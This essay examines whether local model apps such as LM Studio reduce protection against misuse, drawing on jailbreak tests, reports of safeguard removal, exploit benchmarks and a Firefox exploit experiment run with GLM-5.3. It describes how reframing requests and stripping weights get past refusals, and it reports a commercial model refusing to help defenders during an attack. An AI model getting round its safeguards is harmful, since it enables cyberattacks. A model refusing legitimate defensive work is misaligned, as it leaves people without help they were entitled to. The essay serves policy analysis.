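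How much protection a user loses by moving from a hosted service to their own computer depends on the provider. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe using GLM-5.3 to attack test copies of the Firefox browser. They told the model that this was a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them. For this kind of work, moving from Z.ai's service to a private machine would have removed very little protection, while moving from a closely monitored service removes more.

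Users can also add their own safeguards. For example, a programmer can run one of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models on the local server to check each prompt before it reaches another model there. The safeguard model compares the prompt with a written policy, such as the rules for a school's homework helper, and the programmer's software can block any prompt it flags.

The filter works for a school or a business, where the people sending the prompts don't control the machine. It doesn't stop an owner who intends to misuse the machine, because that person won't install it. The first premise therefore holds for the users it concerns.

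### Refusals in the weights

A downloaded model still refuses some requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran GLM-5.3's predecessor on its own cloud servers without adding any filters. CAISI sent the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The jailbreaks also often made its responses less detailed.

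The refusals depended heavily on how the request was framed. The evaluators also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. None was framed as openly malicious, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models in the test, though less often than the other Chinese models.

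All of these results are for the model as Z.ai published it. CAISI warns that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist jailbreaks. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the next version. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude. That difference partly reflects the comparison of an open model with a closed one, since some of the techniques require access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers.

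Models with their built-in safeguards weakened or removed circulate publicly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 of them in July 2026. The count relies on uploaders' own labels and doesn't measure how many people use these models, how capable they are or how many are near-copies of one another.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A modified model isn't necessarily designed for any of these, so the company has to decide which ones break the policy. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, as did similarly marketed models from other people. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed only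 that one.

Experts disagree about what Hugging Face should do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggested that the site reconsider what it hosts. But he accepts that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and points out that nobody controls a model once it is released. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi wants a compromise that lets people customize models without removing nearly all of their restrictions.

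None of them disputes the second premise. Built-in safeguards still matter for people who use a model unmodified, which probably includes most LM Studio users, but someone determined to remove them can do so.

### How much harm the models can do

The best evidence on serious harm comes from tests of hacking ability. One common test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders because it was so good at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. For open-weight models from early to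 late 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), by the Dutch blogger Jeroen Vonk, summarizes the main results from Anthropic's study and a later CAISI assessment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own figures.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410, Claude Mythos Preview |
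| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs | 4% | 6%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100%, best US score |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4%, best US score |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0%, Claude Mythos 5 |
| Z.ai | CyberGym, finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8%, Claude Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's figures make GLM-5.3 look closest to the frontier in building exploits, but Anthropic compared it with a model announced five months earlier. CAISI compared it with the best American models and put it about four months behind. Z.ai itself says GLM-5.3 matches the leading models at finding flaws but is well behind them at exploiting those flaws. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments think open-weight models are dangerous. CAISI, which has no competing product to sell,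 also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

The Firefox experiment is closer to a real attack. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 used this information to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 in computing each. But Ament and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI had first spent much more on preparation, and their Firefox research cost over $100,000 in all. They spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed.

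The security firm Irregular tested models on longer attacks with several stages. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

This ability may not have caused much harm so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, said on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out (Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims rarely know which model an attacker used. If the attacker ran the model privately, no AI company has logs that could identify it.

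In July, American and British government evaluators found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, couldn't run arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. That reassuring result is also out of date, because by the end of September Anthropic had published complete exploits produced by GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

### Would such a model run at home?

Most of this evidence is about models that few LM Studio users could load. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion and needs about 160 GB. Neither fits in the 128 GB of memory on Willison's laptop.

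Large desktops weaken this objection. A machine with 256 GB of memory could hold Flash, and the 2-terabyte Mac Studio cluster that ran Kimi K2.6 would have ample room for the full model. Even Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits in one of Anthropic's sessions, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. Vonk gives the cost as $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

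Renting a server gets around the memory limit. CAISI did this to test GLM-5.2, and LM Studio's core can also run on a rented machine. The hosting company could end the rental, but the customer chooses the model and what filters, if any, to put around it. An attacker may not need to rent a server, since Epoch AI's researchers paid for GLM-5.3 as a hosted service and met no resistance. So although these models are currently too large for ordinary laptops, their size does little to stop criminals with some money from using them.

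The laptop limit may not last long either. If laptop models are about a year behind the frontier and GLM-5.3 is about four months behind it, a laptop model could match GLM-5.3 roughly eight months after its release, in spring 2027. This is a very rough estimate. The one-year lag is for general coding, and small models may be further behind at building exploits.

### Who needs an easy app?

Skilled attackers don't need LM Studio. They can use llama.cpp directly, write their own software or rent servers, so the app saves them perhaps an hour. It makes a difference to people who couldn't otherwise run a model, and whether that adds to the danger depends on what other skills or resources they lack.

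Users attempting advanced hacking probably lack much of what it requires. A researcher told Axios in June that the skill needed to use AI for attacks on a much larger scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so". Much of the AI-written malware that researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). LM Studio makes it easy to start a model, but it doesn't teach users how to choose a target, build a test environment or recognize a working exploit. Epoch AI designed its experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, and preparation still took most of the money.

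Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he worries about the scale of the problem when the modified models are handed to everyone. This concern applies more directly to Hugging Face than to LM Studio. However, LM Studio searches Hugging Face from inside the app, and Hugging Face lets visitors filter its models by the programs that can run them, including LM Studio. Each makes the other more convenient for both harmless and harmful users.

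The fourth premise is more convincing for harms that take little skill, such as the spam and romance scams that Willison listed in 2023. A laptop model can write a persuasive message, and a scammer who runs it at home has no account for a company to ban. The added danger may still be modest, because a single scam message often looks innocent and a hosted model may write it too. But a company that hosts a model can notice when someone sends thousands of similar requests. No public data show how often people use LM Studio, or any other local tool, for scams or attacks.

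Easy-to-use tools also help defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, while under attack in July 2026, turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Analysing an attack can look much like preparing one, so a cautious model may refuse to help defenders. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, so defenders may often not need a modified model.

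Anthropic instead gives trusted defenders access to a closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Anthropic's Mythos Preview programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders. A vetted programme is harder for criminals to enter, but a small organization in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply. A local model is available immediately and keeps details of the attack away from outside companies.

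### Where control remains

The developer has the most control over safeguards, but only until it releases the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay, during which selected security partners worked with the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

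The two-week delay gives defenders a short head start, but it can't make the safeguards permanent. Vonk reports that modified versions appeared within days of the release. The delay also seems to have applied only to the larger model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash but not yet those of GLM-5.3.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model after release, which makes casual users less likely to come across it and addresses part of Woodward's concern. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and it can't stop them from sharing the files elsewhere. The original LLaMA weights spread by torrent, without any hosting site's permission.

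Element Labs could also block certain models in LM Studio by hiding them from search or refusing to load them. Users couldn't easily remove such a block because the app is closed source, but they could switch to another program in a few minutes. The block would therefore mainly affect people who weren't looking for a modified model. The company's acceptable-use policy is a weaker safeguard still, because local chats never reach the company and it can't see breaches. An employer on the Enterprise plan has more control because it can decide which models its staff may run.

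Bionic's cloud models are the exception, because Element Labs and its providers could apply the same kinds of filters and bans as any other hosted service. But they promise to delete prompts after each request, which would make it harder to spot misuse that builds up over weeks.

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets duties specifically for programs that run other companies' models, and no other law or prominent bill appears to do so. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them, and the California law applies to developers that train the largest models. It is unclear whether the EU would regard LM Studio with a model loaded as an AI system, which could bring some general duties. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but the exemption probably would not cover LM Studio because its code is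 closed.

Criminal law still applies to the user. Breaking into a computer is illegal whether the attacker had help from Claude, a local model or nobody. Local use can make the evidence harder to find, because investigators can't ask an AI company for the chats and need the computer itself. If they get it, they may be able to read the chats, since LM Studio saves them as ordinary text files that stay there until the user deletes them.
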